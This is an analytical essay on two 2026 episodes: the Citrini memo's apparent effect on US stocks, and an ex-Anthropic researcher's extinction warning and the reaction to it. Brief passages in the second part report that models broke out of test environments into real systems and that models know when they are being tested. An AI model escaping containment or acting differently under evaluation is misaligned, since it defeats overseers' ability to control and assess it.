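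## The Citrini scenario and the stock market fall of February 2026

Investors can react to an AI scenario within hours, and their reaction is visible in share prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI has worked extremely well and the economy is collapsing as a result. American shares fell the next day, and many commentators blamed the memo.

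Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) opens by stating that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". It ends with a reminder that it is still February 2026, and the authors say they are certain some of the events won't happen. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, developed the memo with Alap Shah, who contributed the idea. In Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a Bloomberg podcast interview, van Geelen gave the scenario a 10 to 15 per cent probability. The memo had about 30 million views by then.

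### From AI agents to an economic crisis

In the memo, the trouble starts with software. By 2026 a competent programmer with an AI agent can copy the main functions of a business program in weeks, so customers threaten to build their own and suppliers have to cut prices. ServiceNow charges clients for each employee who uses its software, so when clients lay off 15 per cent of their staff, they cancel 15 per cent of their licences. ServiceNow responds by laying off its own staff and spending the savings on AI.

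Other companies do the same. One that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its total costs fall by $15 million while its spending on AI quadruples, so demand for AI keeps growing even as the economy shrinks. Better AI then leads to more layoffs. Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake".

Meanwhile, people let AI agents do their shopping. The food delivery company DoorDash depends on customers who open its app out of habit, but an agent checks twenty rival apps and picks the cheapest. Agents also pay in digital currency to avoid the 2 to 3 per cent card fee, which hurts Mastercard and American Express.

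The layoffs mostly affect well-paid office workers. The top tenth of earners account for over half of all consumer spending, so a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 or 4 per cent. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people like her pushes down other drivers' pay. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are laid off too.

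Then borrowers run into trouble. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, partly with money that households had put into life insurance and annuities. In September 2027 the software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 per cent below its peak of about 8,000. House prices are falling in San Francisco and Seattle, and more borrowers with excellent credit records are missing mortgage payments. A full mortgage crisis is feared but has not happened. In the scenario, such a crisis would probably leave shares about 57 per cent below their peak.

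### Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent on the Monday after publication. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, fell 1.1 per cent, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 per cent, or 822 points.

CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) put tariffs first among the causes. On the Friday before the fall, the Supreme Court ruled against many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a temporary 10 per cent tariff the same day and raised it to 15 per cent on Saturday. The European Parliament then paused its approval of a trade deal with the United States, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

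Anthropic also announced new features for its programming tool, Claude Code, which raised doubts about the future of IBM's mainframe computers. IBM's shares fell 13.1 per cent and pulled the Dow down.

The memo named companies, so their shares can be compared with those of companies it did not name. Most of these figures come from Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* and TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*.

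| Share or index | Named in the memo | Fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|
| KKR (investment funds) | Yes | 8.9% |
| Capital One (credit cards) | Yes | Over 8% |
| American Express (credit cards) | Yes | 7.2% |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | Yes | 6.6% |
| Mastercard (card payments) | Yes | 5.8% |
| ServiceNow (software) | Yes | Over 3% |
| IBM (computing) | No | 13.1% |
| Datadog (software) | No | Over 11% |
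| Atlassian and CrowdStrike (software) | No | Over 10% |
| Dow Jones U.S. Bank Index | – | 4.3% |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | – | 3.9% |

Capital One and American Express fell roughly three to four percentage points further than banks in general, which suggests the memo lowered their share prices. The pattern doesn't hold for software. ServiceNow, one of the memo's main examples, fell about as much as other software companies, while several that the memo didn't mention fell around three times as far.

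The comparison could understate the memo's effect, because the memo describes bad loans spreading through the financial system and readers may have sold bank shares too. It could also overstate the effect, because the chosen companies already looked vulnerable to AI, and their shares might have fallen further than others on any day when investors were worried about it.

### How much of the fall the memo caused

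TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the memo the primary reason for the selling, while Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, put Anthropic's announcement ahead of the memo. TechCentral.ie's *Dark AI worldview frightens US stock markets* (2026) linked the memo to IBM's largest one-day fall in 25 years. That link is almost certainly a mistake, given what Anthropic had announced.

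The timing of Monday's fall fits the memo better than the tariffs, but it fits Anthropic's announcement just as well. Sosnick (2026), who writes market commentary for the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged that day and briefly rose. Everyone in the market knew about the tariffs by then, but people were still discovering the memo during the day, even though it had been public since Sunday.

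Economists usually measure the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's movement with the movement predicted from its past relationship to the market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that this is difficult with AI because news about one company often moves the shares of others in different industries. For example, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer all fell after an earlier announcement by Anthropic. On 23 February, two pieces of AI news were affecting overlapping groups of companies at once.

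The memo probably caused much of the extra fall in payment and delivery shares, since nothing else that day singled them out. It contributed less to the fall in the whole market, by an amount nobody can measure precisely. According to Odd Lots, the market rallied later that week after rebuttals appeared, though this doesn't show that the companies named in the memo also recovered.

### Selling without believing the scenario

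An investor can think a scenario very unlikely and still have good reason to sell because of it. Suppose a share index is worth 100 if all goes well and 62 after a 38 per cent crash. If the investor puts the chance of a crash at 2 per cent, the index is worth 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 62, or 99.24. If the scenario raises that estimate to 5 per cent, the index is worth 98.1. That is a fall of about 1.1 per cent, close to what the S&P 500 lost on the Monday.

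In the memo, however, shares rise before they crash, so in June 2028 they are only about 28 per cent below where the S&P 500 stood just before publication. With a loss of that size, the same change of mind lowers fair value by slightly less than 0.9 per cent. The price people are willing to pay might fall by more than this, because most people especially dislike losing money in a recession, when they may also lose their jobs.

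If investors had raised their estimate from 2 per cent to van Geelen's 10 to 15 per cent, the first calculation would give a fall of 3 to 5 per cent. Either investors took the scenario much less seriously than he did, or prices already allowed for some of the risk.

The memo contained no new facts, but readers can still learn from an argument about consequences they had missed. Van Geelen had noticed that bonds were rising while software and financial technology shares were falling, and wanted a single story to explain both. An investor who had never considered AI agents avoiding card fees could reasonably decide after reading the memo that American Express was worth less than they had thought.

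A slightly higher chance of a crash cannot easily explain the 7.2 per cent fall in American Express, though. Investors would have had to raise the probability that it would lose half its value by about 14 percentage points. They were more likely reacting to the claim about card fees, which could be true without any wider crisis. Citrini Research (2026) had described a similar reaction in a post on 11 February. It argued that software shares had been so expensive that the "threat of a threat was enough to reprice them", even if AI did not damage the companies' business.

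Retail shares did well that Monday, and Walmart rose by more than 2 per cent. Investors who expected consumer spending to collapse would probably have sold many of these shares. Walmart is an imperfect test because it sells cheap necessities and can gain customers in a recession, but the pattern suggests that investors took the scenario's threat to particular businesses more seriously than the economic crisis it described.

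### Panic and guesses about other investors

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. Some listeners panicked even though the programme included occasional reminders that it was a dramatisation. Krugman points out that Americans were already anxious because the economy had fallen back into recession and war was approaching. In February 2026 investors were worried about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. The *Financial Times*, quoted by Fortune (2026), likewise thought the market was expensive and "looking for an excuse to fall".

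Historians have since concluded that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938. Journalists may have overstated the memo's effect for a similar reason, since a story about fiction frightening Wall Street is more entertaining than one about tariffs. Krugman wrote only that the memo "may have played a role".

Investors might also have sold because they expected others to sell. Suppose a trader thinks the memo is nonsense but sees a 50 per cent chance that other people's selling will push a share down 4 per cent by tomorrow, and otherwise expects no change. Selling today and buying back tomorrow earns 2 per cent on average, before costs. If enough traders do this, the price falls even if none of them believes the scenario. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. A memo that names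 companies makes it easier to guess which shares others will sell, because each reader knows the others have seen the same companies named as at risk.

These explanations imply different price movements. If investors had reconsidered the risk, prices should have stayed down until they learned something new, whereas after panic or guessing, prices should have recovered without any news. The rally seems to fit panic better, but it followed rebuttals that gave investors a reason to lower their estimates of the risk again. The memo's effect on prices therefore doesn't show how many people believed it.

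### The rebuttals

Most economists who responded rejected the memo's macroeconomics. Tyler Cowen said that "very little is based on sound macroeconomics", and Noah Smith called it a "scary bedtime story", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, described it as an interesting piece of science fiction.

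*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the most detailed reply, which came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. The firm pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and that daily use of AI at work was stable. It argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies were using. If demand made computing more expensive than human labour for some tasks, companies would stop replacing people in those tasks. This would act as a brake on the process, which according to the memo has none.

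The job figures are weak evidence about 2028, because in the memo the layoffs have barely begun in February 2026. Van Geelen responded to the historical pattern by arguing that people did not have to adopt anything new, because companies were adding AI agents to products that millions already used, and the cost of running them was falling fast. The argument about computing power is stronger, but it depends on demand growing faster than AI gets cheaper.

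A more basic objection is that if AI makes goods cheaper to produce, prices fall and customers have more left to spend on other things, while the owners of AI companies spend or invest their profits. Citadel argued that the scenario works only if income from work collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing. Krugman made a similar point but allowed that AI could cause a recession if the losers were deeply in debt and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for this.

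That exception is close to what the memo describes. The memo's second half is mostly about debt, including loans to software companies and $13 trillion of mortgages that lenders granted assuming borrowers would keep their salaries. Krugman's reply therefore leaves open the factual question of whether those debts are large and risky enough to outweigh the gains from cheaper goods, and Citrini Research doesn't establish that they are.

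The memo's claim about wages has some historical support. In Britain's early industrial revolution, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Allen told the *Financial Times* that he thought Britain and the United States had been in another pause since the early 1970s. The first pause supports only the claim that workers can miss out on growth for a long time, because it did not end in financial collapse.

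LessWrong users discussed the memo in a thread also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. One objected that the central bank could simply create money and give it to households. Another replied that the government might fail to do this even if it could. A 95 per cent chance of getting the policy right would still leave a 5 per cent chance of failure, which matters to investors who worry about rare disasters. This reply defends the memo as a warning about an unlikely event, but most critics attacked it as a forecast.

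AI agents have become much more capable since February, but widespread unemployment has not followed. U.S. Bank's *Monthly Economic Outlook* forecasts that unemployment will stay in the low 4 per cent range, far below the memo's 10.2 per cent.

### Shumer's essay

Earlier in February, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, had posted an essay called *Something Big Is Happening* on X, where tens of millions of people viewed it. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people did not realise how much Covid was about to change their lives. He wrote that AI could already do the technical part of his job and that other office work would follow. He advised readers to practise using the best AI models and to put their finances in order.

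Shumer presented his essay as a sincere account of what was happening. Critics could not dismiss it as fiction, but they could point out that he had AI products to sell. He wrote mainly for friends and family outside the industry, and warned them about kinds of work rather than particular shares. Both texts may have added to the anxiety about AI that month, but only the memo gave investors a list of companies to sell.

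### Harm or better-informed prices

A fall in share prices is not necessarily harmful. When a share falls because of a mistaken fear, people who sell lose money to the people who buy from them. If the fear is justified, the fall is useful. A lender who realises in 2026 that AI threatens software companies can charge them more or lend them less, which leaves fewer bad loans if the threat is real. In the memo, much of the damage happens because lenders recognise their losses too late.

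Fear can damage the wider economy, however, if it makes people spend less. Professionals in the memo cut their spending before they lose their jobs, and frightened readers could do the same. If enough did, they would help cause the recession they feared. A 1 per cent stock market fall that partly or wholly reversed within a week was too small to reduce spending much, but a similar memo might do more damage when banks were already weak.

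Markets also have a remedy that the forum users frightened by Roko's basilisk lacked. Anybody who thought the memo was wrong could profit by buying the shares that had fallen, and could then publish their reasons. Rebuttals appeared within days, and readers could compare them with the original. Traders even began betting on the scenario. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, prediction markets count it as having happened if three of five conditions, such as unemployment above 10 per cent, are met before July 2028. The prices in these markets give other people a rough estimate of how likely the scenario is, which will eventually be tested against what happens.

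Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* reports that van Geelen had not expected the memo to move the market and would not have released it for free if he had. Charging for it might have reduced the publicity, but it would also have let paying subscribers sell before everyone else found out. People who write such scenarios can have a worse conflict of interest if they have bet on the shares falling. Fahrutdinov found that Citrini's own portfolio was not prepared for a crash, which is evidence against the firm having made such a bet. The firm later said it had received "semi-credible" death threats over its hypothetical scenarios.

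### How little the scenario depends on a singularity

By 2028, the best AI agents in the memo are smarter than almost all people at almost everything, which is close to superintelligence. But the economic argument only requires agents that can copy business software, compare prices and do a product manager's job cheaply. The agents obey their users throughout, and none has to design its own successor.

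In the break-even model, most of the memo's benefits and harms therefore count whether or not superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still consider the memo worth publishing, or object that it needlessly frightened investors. Someone who expects a singularity might still reject the memo's economics. Citadel argued that businesses will not necessarily adopt AI as fast as it improves, even if it can improve itself. One LessWrong commenter thought that AI as cheap as the memo's would lower prices so far that anyone with modest savings and little debt would be very comfortable. Another asked what would happen to people without savings.

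Investors also have more reason to react to a recession than to human extinction, because selling shares can limit their losses in a recession, while money would be useless after an extinction. A stable stock market is therefore poor evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

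## Jacob Coxon's public warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about human extinction on X. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views five days later. Citrini's memo about a recession drew about 30 million. Coxon mainly told the public what people who build AI believe, rather than describing a course of events as Citrini and *AI 2027* did.

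Coxon came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford, according to the profile *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports. He worked on pretraining rather than safety. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from making Anthropic look more valuable, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

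### What he wrote

In seven posts, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think they must build superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

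Coxon also asked researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down. Altman had reasoned similarly when he proposed OpenAI in 2015.

Coxon's complaint about safety was narrower than many people assumed. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, but he never called it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared it would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". According to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), he considered AI safe for people to use today.

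Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he disclosed no non-public information about what they do (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune). Coxon's posts contained no method that would help anybody build or misuse AI. The new part was his testimony about what unnamed colleagues said privately.

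Some colleagues then publicly confirmed Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called the account broadly accurate.

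The warning therefore claims both that many people at these companies think AI could cause extinction and that they are right. There is now good evidence for the first claim, so it is true information in Bostrom's sense, but nobody knows whether the second is true.

### Why it spread so far

Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post on leaving Anthropic drew about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Both men had worked on safety and gave similar warnings.

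Coxon put the difference down to timing. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Americans had also turned against data centres. Lichtenberg cites a poll in which 64 per cent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. paddo gives more weight to the replies from Hubinger and others, because employers usually stay silent when someone resigns with a warning. The launch was also well prepared, with *The Wall Street Journal* publishing an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post.

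None of these explanations requires Coxon's warning to be more credible than Leike's. Lichtenberg compares the episode to an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. People may also follow one another, like the drivers in Bostrom's Glastonbury example. The view count also overstates the audience, because it includes repeat views by the same person.

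### How a possibility became a date

Coxon reported other people's belief about what could happen by the end of the decade. Within a day, headlines had made it more definite. Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, changed "could" to "can" and "the end of the decade" to 2030. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) also put 2030 in its headline, although its author explained that this was his own interpretation and that he hoped it was wrong. The headline on Forlini's article attributed the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 to Coxon himself, rather than to the people whose belief he was describing.

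In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published two days after the posts, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) rebutted the claim that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Coxon had not predicted that, but he had invited the misunderstanding by giving a date for the danger without a probability. A person can truthfully say that something "could" happen whether they think its chance is 1 per cent or 60 per cent.

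Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade, or by about 2036, at more than 10 per cent. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the decade, the risk up to the end of 2030, Coxon's date, would be a little over 4 per cent. Combining Coxon's date with Hubinger's number would therefore more than double the estimate. Hubinger may well not think the risk is spread evenly, but this isn't clear from his post.

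A deadline is also a stronger claim than most readers would notice. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, an essay for editors, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) separates the steps that would have to happen by the date: developers would have to build AI with dangerous abilities, somebody would have to deploy it, and it would have to defeat the safeguards and then kill everyone. Evidence that AI can carry out a major cyberattack supports only part of this. Davila Montenegro adds that the steps may be linked, so multiplying guessed probabilities for each can mislead. Probability estimates for Roko's basilisk have the same problem.

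He recommends that journalists keep words like "could" in headlines and explain near the top whether a claim comes from an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario. The headlines about Coxon kept some word for possibility but mostly left out that he was reporting other people's opinions. That omission matters more, because readers need to know whose judgement they are being asked to trust.

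A wrong deadline could also make later warnings less credible. If people are still alive in 2031, many will remember the warning as a failed prophecy, even though the original statement would be consistent with that outcome. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport already recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

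### How much insiders' beliefs are worth

Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy, but he valued Coxon's posts as evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Coxon had worked there for about three years, so he was in a position to know. Marcus was alarmed that people who believe their technology is so dangerous have persuaded themselves that it is acceptable to keep building it. This is a reason for alarm even if they are wrong about the danger.

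Axios and Marcus disagreed about whether the employees' belief is evidence of the danger itself. Employees see models before the public does, so Axios thought it would be reckless to ignore them, though it admitted that warnings this vague are impossible to check. Marcus replied that technical skill doesn't make somebody an expert on how the world works. He had never seen a convincing explanation of how an AI with a motive to kill everybody would manage it, and Coxon had not tried to give one.

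People at AI companies may also have been worried before they arrived. Coxon read Bostrom's book as a schoolboy, and Anthropic's founders started the company out of concern about safety. A reader who already knows the arguments in such books learns little from employees who fear extinction because of those arguments, but much more from employees who fear it because of something they have seen in unreleased models. Coxon gave some evidence of the second kind. He told Axios that models know when developers are testing them and think about it, and that this was now an everyday fact of working with them, but outsiders could already find that in published research.

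Journalists disagreed about his standing too. Italiano's headline called him a "top" researcher. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called him junior and found it odd that his resignation had set off a panic, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". Ball mainly objects to the public's assumption that the people who make AI must understand its dangers best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wished she had asked where the number came from.

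Ball's argument that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity doesn't fit the history well, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were telling that story before most of these companies existed. The charge that such warnings help to sell AI is also harder to apply to Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares and attacked another company whose shares he kept.

Other critics wanted details. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that his generalities would lead to terrible policy. Forlini complained that he shared no emails or specific examples of recklessness, and suggested no legislation. She still thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak out, perhaps because his post showed that they could do so without offering proof.

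More detail would have made the posts easier to check and act on, but also riskier. An example of a model escaping control might have shown other people how to reproduce the escape, and publishing internal emails would probably have breached Coxon's obligations to his employers. A regulator could receive such evidence privately. But nothing prevented Coxon from describing harmless evidence in public or stating his own probability.

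### The calls for a slowdown

Within a week of the posts, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. The calls had several possible causes besides Coxon's posts, and some of them came before he resigned.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A few days before Coxon's posts, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said AI was entering a frightening phase. Hours before the posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). The summer's escapes could have prompted all of these statements, including Coxon's.

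Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The next day he responded to Coxon, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The essay itself may not have been a response, since it appeared only four days after Coxon's posts and a chief executive's proposal for the whole industry usually takes longer to prepare. Publicity from the posts might still have affected when the essay appeared or how many people read it.

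Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. He thought Amodei was restating the argument Coxon had resigned over, that Anthropic must build the technology because others would be less careful.

The effect on politicians is clearer in their statements than in their actions. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already been working on such a bill. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Lichtenberg notes that none of the earlier resignations had produced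 such a quick response from both parties. We can't test what would have happened without Coxon's posts, but they very probably made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms AI was already causing.

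The accusation is old. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, found many bold claims with little support, and argued that such speculation hinders efforts to regulate present harms. They mention a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models and that critics saw as steering American policy towards imaginary threats.

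The charge could mean that ordinary people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

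Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

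The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
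| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
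| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven changes in that concern were increases, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. The one decrease, of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

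These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few headlines make people forget about present harms, though months of coverage might have a different effect. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Legislatures and foundations have limited time and money, so they have to choose between harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulation as an open question.

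The events of 2026 suggest that any such effect on politics was not overwhelming. According to Lichtenberg, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new projects. This happened during a year full of warnings about extinction. Opposition might have grown even faster without those warnings, but Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres prepared the public to listen to Coxon.

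Researchers could test the charge by comparing how much time lawmakers spent on present harms before and after a prominent warning. Bareis and his colleagues studied the assumptions in academic papers, so their work cannot show what lawmakers would otherwise have done.

### Distress among readers

Forlini thought the posts were more likely to create anxiety than change. A friend who writes about the arts asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Coxon had given her no answer to pass on. His main appeal was to researchers at AI companies, who must have been only a tiny fraction of the people who saw it, and he told everyone else about a danger without explaining how they could reduce it.

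*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review from August 2026, describes a persistent, poorly defined fear of the future among people who think AI may escape human control. Media stories, imagined scenarios and warnings from prominent experts can strengthen this fear, and people who find uncertainty hard to bear are more vulnerable to it. Coxon's posts fit this description closely because they came from an expert and left the danger undefined.

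Surveys provide little evidence of how common such distress is. In January 2025 researchers gave a standard questionnaire on AI anxiety to 3,270 German adults, as reported in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, or 3.3 per question on a seven-point scale, slightly below the neutral answer of 4. Women, older people and people with less education were the most anxious.

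But the questionnaire is mostly about other fears. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, which used a Chinese version with music students, lists the questionnaire's four subjects as learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, its risks to society, and contact with humanlike machines. Someone terrified of extinction could still get a low score if they were good with computers and had a secure job.

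Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, asked people in Saudi Arabia more directly about existential anxiety. They surveyed each person only once, so they could not show whether a warning made anybody more anxious. For the Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares questioned people before and after a talk on extinction, but they measured how likely and how important people thought the risk was, not how they felt. Someone could raise their estimate by six points without becoming more anxious.

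Warnings therefore probably distress some readers, as Roko's argument did in 2010, but there is no reliable estimate of how many or for how long. With an audience as large as Coxon's, even a rare reaction could affect many people. If 100 million people saw the posts and one in 10,000 became seriously anxious, that would be 10,000 people. Clinicians would want to know about them, even though a survey of 3,000 adults would probably miss them all.

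Coxon could have reduced the distress without weakening his warning. His posts could have said that today's AI is safe to use, as he told CBS, and included a probability and something an ordinary reader could do. Other people soon suggested that readers contact their legislators.

### Fear of AI and violence

Someone convinced that a few companies are about to kill everybody might decide that attacking them is justified. Linking a particular attack to a warning requires knowing the attacker's motive, which is hard to establish. The best evidence is what the person wrote beforehand, told the police or admitted in court. A prosecutor's account of the motive is weaker evidence, because the defence may dispute it.

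Reading a warning or belonging to a campaign group is much weaker evidence. If 40 per cent of adults had seen Coxon's posts, about 40 per cent of the people who attacked an AI company would have seen them too, even if the posts had influenced nobody. Some of those attackers would have had other motives, such as a lost job, a nearby data centre or a delusion. Membership of a group opposed to AI is rarer, so it is better evidence of a person's opinions. But somebody who already wanted to hurt AI executives might join such a group for that reason, and most members of any large group never attack anyone.

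A warning's recommendations probably matter too. Coxon asked researchers to speak up and raised the possibility of a ban, both lawful steps. A reader who thinks lawful methods might work has less reason to consider violence, so despair may be more dangerous than fear. People who write about AI can also receive threats, as Citrini found after its memo.

### Why the harms do not wait for superintelligence

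Coxon's posts could cause some harms whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. A reader could lose sleep over them, or a frightened attacker could hurt an employee. In the publication model, both harms are part of H0, the harm a text does in either case. The warning's main benefit exists only if there is a danger to reduce.

An invented example shows how far this separates believers from sceptics. If 100 million people each worried for ten minutes, they would worry for about 1,900 years in total. If an hour of worry were as bad as losing an hour of life, which surely overstates the harm, this would be equivalent to about 48 people each dying 40 years early. Since extinction would kill over eight billion people, the posts would offset that harm if they reduced the probability of extinction by about six in a billion.

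For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, that means removing about one part in 17 million of the risk, which posts with this much publicity could plausibly do. For someone who puts the risk at one in a million, the posts would have to remove about 0.6 per cent of it, which is a lot to expect from seven posts. Someone who rules out extinction will count only the worry. But anyone who believes in the risk also has to consider that the posts might increase it, for example by persuading another government to join the race. An increase of six in a billion would double the harm.

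If the warning distracts politicians from people whom a biased algorithm has refused a loan, those people suffer whatever happens with superintelligence. But someone who thinks extinction is likely might accept that harm, and would say that politicians were already distracted from the risk of extinction before the warning.

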